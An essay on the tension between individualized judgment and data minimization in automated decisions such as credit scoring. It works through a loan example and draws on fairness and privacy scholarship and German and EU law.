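# Personal Context and Data Minimization in Automated Decisions about Individuals

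## Group averages, individual judgments and data minimization

An automated decision system takes recorded facts about a person and returns either a decision or a score that someone else uses to make one. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applications, and welfare agencies to look for fraud, and some American courts consult them at sentencing. A system with only a few facts about an applicant can do little more than treat that applicant as the average of everyone who shares those facts. To tell those people apart, it needs more facts, which someone must collect, infer or ask for. European data protection law directs organisations to limit that collection. Gathering more data therefore helps answer the complaint that a bank treats applicants as statistics, but adds to the complaint that it knows too much about them.

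### How a score becomes a decision

A scoring system is built from a file of past cases. A lender's file has a row for each earlier borrower and a column for each recorded fact, or feature, such as district, income or years in the current job. Another column records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A developer uses the rows to fit a model, which is a formula that links the features to the outcome. The lender enters a new applicant's features, and the model returns a probability, say a 12% chance of default. The lender then refuses applicants whose probability is above a cutoff, which it chooses based on money and policy. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan will set the cutoff low.

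In *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Wilfried Hinsch (2022) defines a profile as the conditional probability that a person i has some hidden trait G, given that the person has the visible characteristics F: p(Gᵢ | Fᵢ) = α. The visible characteristics need only correlate reliably with the hidden trait, not cause it.

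The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described the same reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. According to the CJEU, scoring assumes that one can place a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predict similar behaviour from how that group behaved. The woman who brought the case had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but withheld the facts behind the score and their weights, citing trade secrecy. Even if those facts included her own payment history, SCHUFA could learn how well such a history predicted future payment only from how other people later behaved.

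### One thousand loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from one district apply for a loan. If the lender approved them all, 200 would default and 800 would repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 15%, and at first it knows only each applicant's district.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have some trait or outcome. Here the base rate of default is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The reference class is the group whose base rate the lender uses to judge a person, in this case the district. Because all the applicants look identical on file, each gets a score of 20%, and the lender refuses them all, including the 800 who would repay.

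This is statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to what is true on average of a group they belong to. The term does not imply hostility or faulty arithmetic. The lender may have nothing against the district, and its figure of 20% is correct. Hinsch notes that scholars introduced the term to account for patterns of disadvantage that need not involve contempt for anyone.

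Now the lender also learns whether each applicant has a clean rent record. Of the 600 who do, 30 would default, a risk of 5%. Of the 400 who do not, 170 would default, a risk of 42.5%. The lender accepts the 600 and refuses the 400.

| What the lender knows | Loans granted | Granted, then default | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District only | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
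| District and rent record | 600 | 30 | 170 | 230 |

Both the applicants and the lender gain from this. A 15% cutoff suits a lender that loses about 5.7 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because a loan with a 15% risk of default then breaks even. One unit here is the profit on one repaid loan. Refusing everybody earned the lender nothing, and accepting everybody would have lost it about 333 units. With the rent records, it earns 570 units on the repaid loans and loses 170 on the 30 defaults, a net gain of 400.

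The 230 applicants who would repay but lack a clean rent record now have an estimated risk of 42.5%, up from 20%. This lender would have refused them anyway. A lender with a 25% cutoff would have accepted the whole district without the rent records, but would refuse these 230 after seeing their records. More information reduces the total number of mistaken refusals in the original example, but it does not help every applicant, and with another cutoff it can add mistaken refusals where there were none.

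Adding the rent record is an example of individualization, which means basing a decision on more of the relevant facts about a person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) also gives a loan example, in which a rule that uses age, home address and occupation is more individualized than one that uses only age and address.

Even individualized judgments, however, rely on groups. The lender judges a tenant with a clean record by what other tenants with clean records went on to do. Hinsch argues that all knowledge of persons has this form, because we understand anybody through general characteristics that others share. He argues that "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and that neither can hold as a strict principle. Cen and Raghavan make a similar observation but find it more troubling. They point out that a prediction about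 a student holds that student responsible for how earlier students performed, and that adding detail only makes those earlier students more similar to the one being judged. Both views can be right, because reasoning from groups may be unavoidable and still harm a person who differs from the group.

Everyone belongs to many reference classes, so someone has to choose among them. In Hinsch's example, borrowers in a neighbourhood may default often while self-employed women there default rarely. Hinsch holds that sound statistics requires the most specific class that the available evidence supports. But each added fact makes the class smaller. Cen and Raghavan imagine a medical model that compares a patient with similar earlier patients. A data scientist extends its inputs from current height and weight to height and weight in every year of life, and hardly any similar patients remain. The same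 would happen in the district, where ten yes-or-no facts would sort people into 1,024 possible classes, more than there are applicants.

The lender still refuses 230 people who would repay because it is uncertain who will repay. Part of this uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, and comes from lacking facts the lender could have had. The rest is irreducible, or aleatoric, which means that no information available at the time of the decision could remove it. In Cen and Raghavan's illustration, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature improves if the forecaster knows today's temperature as well as past years' figures, but no information available today can show for certain how the wind will change overnight.

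A common measure of doubt about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. With the district alone, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every applicant. Adding the rent record lowers the average across the 1,000 applicants to about 0.126. The record removes roughly a fifth of the doubt but 71% of the mistaken refusals, because a refusal depends only on which side of the cutoff a person lands. Income or savings might remove some of the remaining doubt. But some of it may come from events that even the applicant cannot foresee, such as losing her job next spring, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much.

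### Data minimization

The lender's natural next step is to keep asking for information, but the principle of data minimization constrains this. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, though "adequate" can sometimes call for more data. Biega and Finck (2021) explain in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that data an organisation holds beyond its need can leak or feed wrong conclusions about a person. Limiting such data also helps maintain a balance of power between people and the organisations that keep records on them.

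Whether the lender needs the rent record depends on how its purpose is described. If the purpose is only to avoid defaults, the applicant's district is enough, since the lender could avoid defaults by refusing everyone. But the district is plainly too little information for a lender whose purpose is to lend to people who will repay. Much of the disagreement over data minimization comes from describing the purpose differently.

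A new § 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026 and changed which data credit scores can use. The text, given in the Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), excludes addresses, age, sex, name, data from social networks, and payments into and out of bank accounts. It also excludes special category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly and which covers health, ethnicity, religion and similar matters. The previous rule let scorers use addresses if they also used other data and notified the person.

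A scorer bound by § 37a could not use the district in the loan example. The provision also excludes bank payments, which are among the most direct evidence of whether a tenant pays on time. According to iff's *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), a statement from a financial services institute in Hamburg, address data can produce unfair ratings, while account data reveal too much of a person's private life. The exclusions therefore remove both a crude group average and evidence about the individual that could be used instead, though a lender could still ask for a landlord's reference.

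The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, limits the direct application of § 37a to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. For scoring outside that article, the authorities still expect organisations to consider the reasoning behind the list when they justify their use of data.

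### What the data are for, and what kind of fact they are

People who argue about "using" personal data may have different activities in mind. A developer training a model needs many old cases with known outcomes, and the lender is not deciding anything about the people in them. A lender deciding whether to give one applicant a loan needs that applicant's features. An auditor checking the system for bias may need facts that were used in neither training nor the decision. For instance, finding out whether the 230 good payers without loans come mostly from one ethnic group requires data on ethnicity.

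Limiting data affects the training of a model differently from the checking of it. Biega and Finck report that extra training data often bring diminishing returns, and that researchers have devised methods that stop collecting data once more would add little. They warn that removing sensitive attributes makes it harder for a company to audit its own product for fairness. They also suggest that training a general model might count as statistical analysis, which the GDPR treats more leniently, but that applying the model to an individual would not. This distinction can be hard to draw because some recommendation systems use the same records both to build the model and to produce each person's results.

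Facts about a person also differ in kind. A clean rent record is a predictive fact, useful to a lender because it correlates with repayment, which the lender can test. Group membership, such as sex, ethnicity or religion, may also predict something, but many of these characteristics are protected traits. The law restricts differential treatment based on them, and people object to their use even when the correlation is real. A predictive fact can also indicate a protected trait. In a city where ethnic groups live apart, for example, a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a recorded fact that stands in for one that is hidden or unknown.

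A person's file may also leave out her reasons and circumstances. One of the 400 without a clean record might have held back two months' rent because the landlord would not repair the heating. On file, she would look the same as a tenant who ran out of money. She could explain this to a loan officer, but Cen and Raghavan observe that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and cannot take in a kind of fact that was absent from the training data. A language model could read her explanation, though someone would still have to decide how much it should count. An explanation may also matter for reasons other than prediction. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which Cen and Raghavan discuss, the US Supreme Court required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing a death sentence. Such a rule is partly about what a person deserves,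 which a more accurate forecast would not settle.

### Four views

People who favour using more information see the 800 mistaken refusals as the main harm and more relevant facts as the remedy. People who favour limiting what the decision-maker may know reply that some facts are harmful once recorded, because they expose the person, invite bias or give the organisation power over them. Advocates of a hearing argue that recorded facts cannot replace the chance to explain oneself to someone who can change the outcome. A fourth view is that a system should ask each person only for the information needed to decide their case, so that an applicant whose case is already clear gives up nothing more.

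## The case for using more information about the person

People who want decision-makers to use more information accept the use of averages, but object when a decision-maker relies on a crude average although a better one is available. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen turned this idea into a definition in his 2011 article *We Are All Different*: X treats Y as an individual if and only if X decides how to treat Y using all the relevant information X could reasonably find out, including statistics. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, calls this the "use all your information" conception.

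Three lenders show how the definition works. The first has only the applicants' district and cannot get anything else. It gives 1,000 people the same score of 20% but still treats each of them as an individual. The second has rent records on file but scores by district to save time. Its score of 20% is just as correct, but it does not treat any applicant as an individual. The third reads an applicant's clean rent record but refuses, on principle, to look up how tenants with such records usually repay. It fails too, because that statistic is relevant and available. A lender wrongs an applicant by ignoring relevant, available information, whether that is a personal fact or a base rate.

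Philosophers had reason to want a definition like this, because much innocent behaviour would be wrong if judging people by their group were wrong in itself. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and turns for help to someone in a uniform. The child is judging a stranger by apparent group membership, and nobody would blame her. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition she does nothing wrong, since she has little other information about the stranger.

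Many decisions are still wrong under this definition. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss an admissions officer who discards an application because the applicant's name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, even though he has the applicant's CV in front of him and could learn far more from it. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, describes an employer who puts résumés from graduates of colleges she knows to be good in the "yes" pile, and those from graduates of foreign colleges she has never heard of in the "no" pile. TheRejected graduates may be as good as the others, but they lose out because she doesn't know about their colleges, which she might be able to fix with a few minutes' reading.

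### What "reasonably available" concedes

Beeghly points out that whether information is reasonably available depends on how easy it is to get and what it costs. In the loan example, the rent records raised the lender's profit by 400 units over 1,000 applicants, so checking them is profitable if it costs less than 0.4 units per applicant. If it costs more, a lender that considers only its own profit will not check, even though 570 people who would have repaid then get no loan. The definition does not specify how much the lender must spend for their sake.

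Hiring raises the same difficulty. In Scholes's main example, an employer has twelve good candidates and five interview slots, and drops two smokers because smokers are on average less productive. Interviewing all twelve would mean seven more interviews. The extra interviews are probably reasonable for a senior post but probably not for a week's temporary work.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition does not mention privacy, but the word "reasonably" allows for it. A lender could learn a lot by reading its applicants' private messages, but few people would call those messages reasonably available. The law can also make information unavailable. A German scorer bound by § 37a may not use bank payments, so it does not fail anyone by leaving them out.

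This makes the definition compatible with data minimization, but it also means that if a legislature allowed the lender to use only the district, the lender could refuse all 1,000 applicants and still be treating them as individuals. Anyone who thinks the 800 good payers would have a complaint even then needs a further argument that deciding on so little information is unfair.

### Why too little information can be unfair

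In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) objects less to the logic of statistical discrimination than to the information it relies on. Estimates based on too little information are unreliable and, he holds, "to some extent unfair". His example is an employer who notices that women leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men, and who therefore hesitates to promote any woman. But an ambitious applicant also has an age, an education and a professional record. An employer who considers only her sex judges her by the behavior of women who may have nothing else in common with her.

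Hinsch concedes that a woman's sex may still count against her after the employer has taken everything else into account. But this happens only if women leave their jobs more often than men of the same age, education and record. If those facts explain the whole difference in how often men and women leave, her sex adds nothing to the employer's estimate of whether she will leave.

Hinsch (2022) explains that missing evidence inflates the estimated risk for people whose other facts would lower it. This adds false positives, meaning people wrongly predicted to have the unwanted trait, such as the 570 good payers with clean rent records. Hinsch then borrows Aristotle's virtue of equity, the capacity to depart from a sound general rule when it plainly gives the wrong result. Acting on a statistically sound profile can be fair without fuller information, but it becomes unfair once the decision-maker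 knows, or could easily find out, that the profile is wrong about this person. Suppose the tenant who withheld rent over the broken heating brings the loan officer her letters to the landlord and proof of her savings. If these show that she will repay, the officer can no longer fairly refuse her based on the average for the 400 people without a clean record.

The main rival to this approach is fairness through unawareness, which tries to prevent discrimination by withholding protected traits from the decision-maker. SCHUFA, for example, leaves gender out of its scores. Hinsch credits the strategy with real progress since the 1960s, but he thinks it rests on a mistaken idea of discrimination. Lists of protected traits record which groups have suffered in the past but don't show why the treatment was wrong, so they give no guidance on new cases. Insurers charge young drivers more, and most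 people accept this although age is on many lists. Meanwhile, a scoring model may disadvantage people for their lifestyle, their social background, or a combination of features so specific that nobody had noticed the group.

Withholding a trait can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women cause fewer car accidents than men on average, yet under gender-blind pricing they pay the same premiums. Hinsch suspects that something similar may happen in credit, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. He also objects on practical grounds that any dataset rich enough to be useful will contain proxies from which a model can recover the missing trait.

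Hinsch proposes replacing unawareness with a test of equal predictive value. Suppose the district's 1,000 applicants come from two ethnic groups of 500 each, and fewer members of group B have clean rent records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, so granted | 340 | 260 |
| Granted, then default | 17 (5%) | 13 (5%) |
| No clean record, so refused | 160 | 240 |
| Refused, would default | 68 (42.5%) | 102 (42.5%) |
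| Good payers refused | 92 of 415 (22%) | 138 of 385 (36%) |

In both groups, 42.5% of the people refused would have defaulted. Because a refusal is equally reliable in each group, Hinsch concludes that the procedure does not discriminate. But someone who would repay is much more likely to be turned away if they are in group B. Many researchers consider comparing refusals among people who would repay an equally good measure of fairness. Hinsch disagrees, because the lender does not know who would repay when it decides. He treats the gap between 22% and 36% as a matter of distributive justice, to be judged separately from the procedure.

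He also requires the risk of error to be reasonable for everybody, whatever their group. The lender does badly by this standard, because 57.5% of the people it refuses would have repaid. Unless it is willing to make loans on which it expects to lose money, it can reduce that figure only by learning more about the 400.

### Fairness through awareness

Hinsch's test compares groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people. Their principle is that a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are alike for the task, and they express it as an inequality that must hold for every pair:

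D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The letters x and y stand for two individuals, such as loan applicants, and M is the decision rule. The rule may involve chance, so M(x) is a set of probabilities over outcomes, such as a 60% chance of a loan and a 40% chance of refusal. Using probabilities allows slightly different people to get slightly different treatment, whereas a rule that can only grant or refuse must treat them either identically or as opposites.

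D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. One version adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the total. With only two outcomes, this is the gap between the two applicants' chances of a loan. d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. Under this rule, the gap in treatment may not exceed the relevant difference between the people. Mathematicians call such a rule Lipschitz.

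Within that limit, the decision-maker may pursue its own interests. Dwork and colleagues show that finding the most profitable rule that obeys the condition is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

Applicant x, from one half of the district, has a clean rent record and a 5% risk of default. Applicant y, from the other half, has no clean record and a 42.5% risk. The lender breaks even at a 15% risk of default, so a loan to x earns 0.67 units on average and a loan to y loses 1.83. The lender's best rule depends on d.

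| d(x, y) | Chance of a loan for x | Chance of a loan for y | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Without the rent record, the two files are identical, so any measure computed from them gives d(x, y) = 0. The condition then requires D to be 0 as well, so x and y must have the same chance of a loan. Lending to both would lose 1.17 units on average, so the lender refuses both, and applicant x loses a loan because a fact in her favour is missing.

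The inequality allows this result because it limits how differently a lender may treat two people but never requires a difference. Dwork and colleagues note that a rule giving everyone the same chances always satisfies the inequality. The lender's motive for distinguishing x from y is its own profit.

A lender that knows too little about people can break the condition in the opposite case, where two people look different on file but are alike in what matters. Suppose a regulator has decided that withholding rent over broken heating hardly counts, and sets d(x, z) at 0.1, where z is the tenant who withheld it. The lender sees only that z has no clean record. If it gives x a 60% chance and z none, the gap of 0.6 is six times what the rule allows. To comply, the lender has to either find out why z withheld the rent or treat everyone whose file looks like hers almost as well as x.

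Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than the lender setting it. They want the measure to reflect who is truly similar or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They also want it to be public and open to revision. This measure is the "awareness" in their title. It may take account of group membership if the same fact means different things in different groups. They mention admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

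Awareness also does not require the lender to see everything. Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertising network that tracked visitors to websites and sorted them into 66 market segments. Capital One used these segments to choose which credit card to show each person. In their scheme, a trusted data owner, here the network, would hold the personal data and apply the fair rule, and the bank would state only how much it gains or loses from each outcome. This keeps the data away from the party with the strongest motive to misuse them. However, somebody still has to collect the data, and an advertising network is an odd choice for that role.

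Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone in the database, uses the same inequality as this condition but compares databases instead of people. For databases, d grows with the number of records in which the two differ, so databases that differ in one person's record must yield nearly the same answers. Dwork and colleagues take this as a sign that techniques for protecting privacy can also serve fairness.

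### Simple rules, proxies and disadvantaged groups

The examples so far show more information helping individuals whom a crude average misjudges. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that crude rules also harm disadvantaged groups as a whole. Their model rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a person's expected outcome depends only on her features, so group membership adds no information once the features are known. The second is that the better the features, the smaller the disadvantaged group's share of the people who have them. A simple rule lumps together people who differ in some feature and ranks each set of people by its average. The decision-maker accepts people from the top of the ranking until the places run out.

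"Simplicity Creates Inequity" proves that for every simple rule that ignores some of the candidates' features, there is a more complex one that selects better candidates and also selects more of them from the disadvantaged group. It also proves that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. A decision-maker who has all the features gains nothing from knowing a candidate's group, but when some features are removed, group membership becomes informative and counts against disadvantaged candidates.

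The two ethnic groups in the district fit these assumptions. Suppose a public fund must make exactly 260 loans. If it knows only the district, it can do no better than a lottery, which gives about 130 loans to group B, the disadvantaged group, and leads to 52 defaults. If it instead uses a more complex rule to select the 260 members of group B with clean rent records, all the loans go to that group and only 13 borrowers default.

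Without the rent records, the fund could still reduce defaults by using ethnicity. Group A has a default rate of 17% and group B 23%, so lending only to group A would cut expected defaults from 52 to about 44. With the records, the fund no longer has this incentive, because applicants with a clean record have a 5% risk in either group.

The theorem shows less than its title might suggest. The better rule in the example uses both ethnicity and the rent record, and discrimination law may well forbid the use of ethnicity. If the fund added only the rent record and held a lottery among the 600 people with clean records, group B would get about 113 loans, fewer than the 130 it got when the fund knew nothing. The same record raises group B's loans from zero to 260 at the original lender, which had refused everyone. Whether an extra fact helps a disadvantaged group therefore depends partly on whether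 its members are competing for a fixed number of places. The assumption that the features include everything relevant is also a strong one, because any real file leaves things out.

Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor, had applied similar reasoning to privacy law in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2008). An employer who wants to avoid hiring people with criminal convictions may guess from race, sex or age when the records are hard to get. The secrecy that protects some applicants then harms others who have no convictions but belong to a group with a high conviction rate. Strahilevitz concluded that a government could fight discrimination by making information about individuals easier to obtain, so that employers have less use for information about groups.

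His argument covers only discrimination that comes from guessing. An employer who dislikes a group will not change his mind on seeing a clean record. Openness also harms people with bad records, who may come disproportionately from the group it was supposed to help. A legislature could try to hide the record and ban the proxies together, as § 37a does with bank payments and addresses, but Hinsch's point about the number of available proxies suggests that such a ban will miss some of them. Studies of hiring and credit have tested how far employers and lenders fall back on group averages.

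### Bigots and cups

Beeghly accepts that the "use all your information" conception avoids absurdity, but denies that it can explain why stereotyping is wrong. She rejects the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. Such a theory has to identify which cases are wrong and correctly explain why, and she argues that it does neither.

Beeghly's counterexample for the first task is set in 1965 at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose staff refused to serve anyone who looked gay. A man riding past on a bus sees the protesters outside and thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect that kept outside information from him, and he cannot get off the bus to talk to anyone. He has used all the relevant information reasonably available to him, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition he treats the protesters as individuals. A more sheltered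 life would only strengthen this defence. Beeghly finds that conclusion incredible, and it is hard to disagree.

A scoring company could similarly excuse itself by saying that its database contained nothing better than postcodes. That excuse is weaker than the bigot's because the company chose what to collect. Information can reasonably count as available if the company could have obtained it before it began scoring people. This broader definition does not help with the man on the bus, who never had such a choice.

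For the second task, Beeghly imagines a woman, Fatima, who misjudges a cup in her cupboard because she has not used all the information she could easily get. She has failed to treat the cup as an individual, but she has not wronged it. If the same failure wrongs a person, something else must explain why, such as the respect we owe to people. Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, makes a related complaint, quoted by Munch and Knudsen, that the definition reduces a particular way of wronging someone to a general demand for "epistemic conscientiousness", or care with evidence.

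Lippert-Rasmussen has an answer to this, because he does not claim that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. Deborah Hellman (2014), reviewing his book *Born Free and Equal?*, describes his account of wrongful discrimination as based on harm. On this view, ignoring information about a person is wrong when it makes her worse off, as when she is denied a loan she would have repaid. This deals with the cup quite well, since a cup cannot be made worse off. Harm can also explain what is wrong with many stereotypes that no available evidence would have corrected, though perhaps not what is wrong when a man on a bus has a stereotyped thought and keeps it to himself.

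Beeghly concludes that there may be a duty to treat people as individuals, provided that a deeper value such as respect supports it and nobody expects it to cover every wrongful case. These conditions seriously limit the theory, but they limit the case for better-informed lending less. A refused applicant who would have repaid does not need a complete theory of stereotyping to complain about the lost loan or the record that the lender did not check.

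Eidelson's alternative has more consequences for what a lender should collect. He asks decision-makers to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and not to disparage her capacity to choose. A rent record, unlike a person's sex, is at least partly evidence of her choices. Munch and Knudsen object that someone who wrongfully locks a person up violates her autonomy without necessarily overlooking her individuality. They instead take treating people as individuals to mean treating them as agents, with attention to their beliefs, desires and intentions.

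On either account, a lender with ten thousand predictive facts about z could still fail her if none of them showed why she stopped paying rent. Both accounts support learning more about people, but only some kinds of information. A lender that followed them might collect fewer facts overall than one that collected whatever predicts default.

### The missing similarity measure

A more practical objection to fairness through awareness is that nobody has the measure d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls this lack the major shortcoming of the original proposal and says it has arguably held back practical use. Even a measure that covered everyone in the training data would not provide a way to compare a new applicant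 with them.

More data alone will not determine d, because people can agree on every fact about two applicants and still disagree about how similar they are. If similarity means similar risk of default, x and z may be far apart (0.375 by the lender's own statistics), but they may be almost identical if it means having behaved equally responsibly. A lender and a tenants' association would choose different measures, and each could claim to be fully aware of the facts. Each would then have to satisfy the inequality under the measure it had chosen.

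Defenders can reply that institutions already use such measures without admitting it. Lenders treat applicants with similar credit scores alike, and colleges that combine grades with test results do the same with their applicants. Dwork and colleagues want these measures made public so that people who disagree can at least argue about the same measure. This is a good reason for openness, although publishing a measure does not make it right.

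Researchers have also looked for ways to build d, including learning it from data. Binns describes a method that sorts people into clusters around typical cases and treats members of the same cluster as similar. It can also place newcomers in these clusters. But a method trained on the lender's files inherits their gaps, and would group z with y for the same reason the lender did.

Another way is to ask people. Dwork and colleagues imagine a panel of experts who know the right distance between any two individuals but charge for their time. One thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, so the panel can judge only a small fraction. The problem is to find the fewest questions that will yield a measure never wrong by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, every estimated distance would lie between half and double the true one. Dwork and colleagues expect computers to do much of the work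 within a single group, but think that comparisons across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field.

Later researchers took up the idea of asking people. Binns mentions work that learns a measure from ethical experts' judgments on pairs of candidates, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to a proposal by Christina Ilvento that uses a human arbiter. The arbiter would need to know about the heating to judge whether x and z are alike.

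## The case for limiting what the decision-maker may know

People who want to limit what decision-makers know think the facts behind a decision can make it unfair, even when they are accurate and improve the forecast. An arbiter who asks a tenant why she withheld her rent will hear about the heating, but he may also hear about her asthma, her separation and the job she lost in March. All of this may be true, and some of it may help predict whether she will repay a loan. Proponents of limits think she could still object if a lender used it.

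The fairness objection is harder to outweigh than the privacy objection. The tenant's embarrassment can be weighed against the 570 good payers who got loans once the lender had the rent records, and the loans would probably matter more. On the fairness view, however, no one should be denied a loan because of asthma, whatever it predicts, and the safest way to ensure this is for the lender never to learn of it. Several arguments support limits of this kind, but they differ in which facts they would exclude.

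### Facts outside their setting

People share personal facts in particular settings, each with its own expectations about where the facts may go next. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting and violates it otherwise. A patient who tells her doctor about her asthma to get treatment expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not a bank.

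Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes norms for sharing information with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes. Suppose a tenant asks her landlord to confirm to a lender that she pays on time. The landlord could instead sell his ledger to a data broker, who sells it to the same lender. The lender learns the same fact about her either way, but the sender and the transmission principle are different, and the sale probably breaches the norms of renting a home.

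Nissenbaum connects contextual integrity to fairness by building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice." Walzer argued that each area of social life has its own standards for distributing what it offers, so wealth, for instance, should not buy political office. Similarly, when a lender rejects a patient because of a diagnosis, a disadvantage in medicine becomes a disadvantage in credit. Nissenbaum's 2004 article is about public surveillance, which she calls "injustice and even tyranny" because it violates contextual integrity.

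Nissenbaum denies that privacy means secrecy or data minimization, and she considers it normal for landlords to expect details of a tenant's finances. On her theory, a lender could do wrong by buying a single fact about an applicant from a pharmacy, but do nothing wrong by reading fifty facts that the applicant supplied.

The theory is less definite about new practices, which have no settled norms. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, describes its two-step test for them in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). An analyst first looks for an established setting that resembles the new one and treats any departure from its norms as suspect. The analyst then asks whether the suspect flow still serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting. Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted this test, companies would usually win, because they have more money and more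 litigation experience. In the loan example, a lender that bought the landlord's ledger could argue that 570 extra loans serve the purpose of credit, and the tenant would have to respond with a harm that is much harder to count. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

### Facts the decision-maker never had

Jessica Roberts's *Protecting privacy to prevent discrimination* (2015) starts from the point that nobody can take account of information they do not have. A law against discrimination usually lets an employer learn a fact but forbids acting on it, while a privacy law can stop the employer from learning it.

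Roberts's main example is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). Early state laws let employers obtain genetic information but not use it to discriminate. GINA forbids both. Many scholars had treated the ban on acquiring the information as a privacy rule with its own aims. Roberts argues that Congress meant it to prevent discrimination, because Congress placed the ban in the antidiscrimination part of the statute rather than the part on confidentiality.

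A ban on using genetic test results can miss discrimination that is hard to detect. One woman Roberts quotes compares her position to that of young women whom employers expect to take maternity leave. She says that even well-meaning managers have reservations and may quietly give such employees less of the work. An employee would struggle to prove this in court, and the manager might not be aware of doing it. Withholding the test result from the manager prevents it from influencing how they assign work.

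The protection fails if the manager can see or guess the trait. Roberts accepts that race and sex are often obvious on meeting someone, and expects privacy law to offer more protection for less visible traits such as religion, national origin and genetic information. Strahilevitz raised the problem of guessing in relation to criminal records, but Roberts's strategy suits genetic information well because most employers have little basis for guessing it.

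Even so, GINA's record is mixed. In *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (2019), Areheart and Roberts concede that the law may have failed to calm people's anxieties about genetic testing, and they defend it mainly as a protection for employees' privacy.

### Outliving a record

A lender that uses every relevant fact will keep an old default on file for as long as the default helps predict repayment. Suppose people who defaulted once, twelve years ago, now default at a rate of 16%, while otherwise similar applicants default at 14%. If the lender's cutoff is a 15% risk of default, it will accept everyone in the second group and refuse everyone in the first, and nothing the former defaulters do now will remove the entry from their records.

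Joël Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues in a 2026 commentary that people need room "to recover, to start again", and that without it "the future hardens around the past". His argument applies to accurate records as well as false ones. He also thinks permanent records lead people to avoid a clinic or a protest that might later count against them. Roberts gives some evidence of this from before the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, when some people avoided genetic tests because they feared how employers or insurers would use the results.

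Erasing records of old defaults can cost the lender little. With the lender's earlier figures, a loan at a 16% risk of default loses 0.07 units on average, about a fifteenth of the profit on a repaid loan. But erasure may also hurt other applicants. If more than half of the applicants in this example had an old default, the average risk would be above 15%, and a lender that couldn't tell the applicants apart would refuse them all.

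Data protection law already sets some limits on keeping records. Biega and Finck report that in 2020 Spain's data protection authority fined a bank that was still processing a customer's data sixteen years after their business relationship ended.

### The power of those who keep files

The organisation that keeps a file usually knows what is in it and how others use it, while the person it describes may not know that it exists. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, describe how this harmed Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. The Red Cross refused her a job after ChoicePoint, a background-check company, reported that she had been charged with intent to make and sell methamphetamine. The person charged was another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint said it could not alter its sources, so its next instant report would repeat the mistake. Taylor later found at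 least ten other companies supplying false reports about her.

In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a product that checks criminal records for landlords. The manager received a report that Mikhail had a disqualifying record, with no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager refused him and had no details to give his mother, so she could not find out what she had to disprove.

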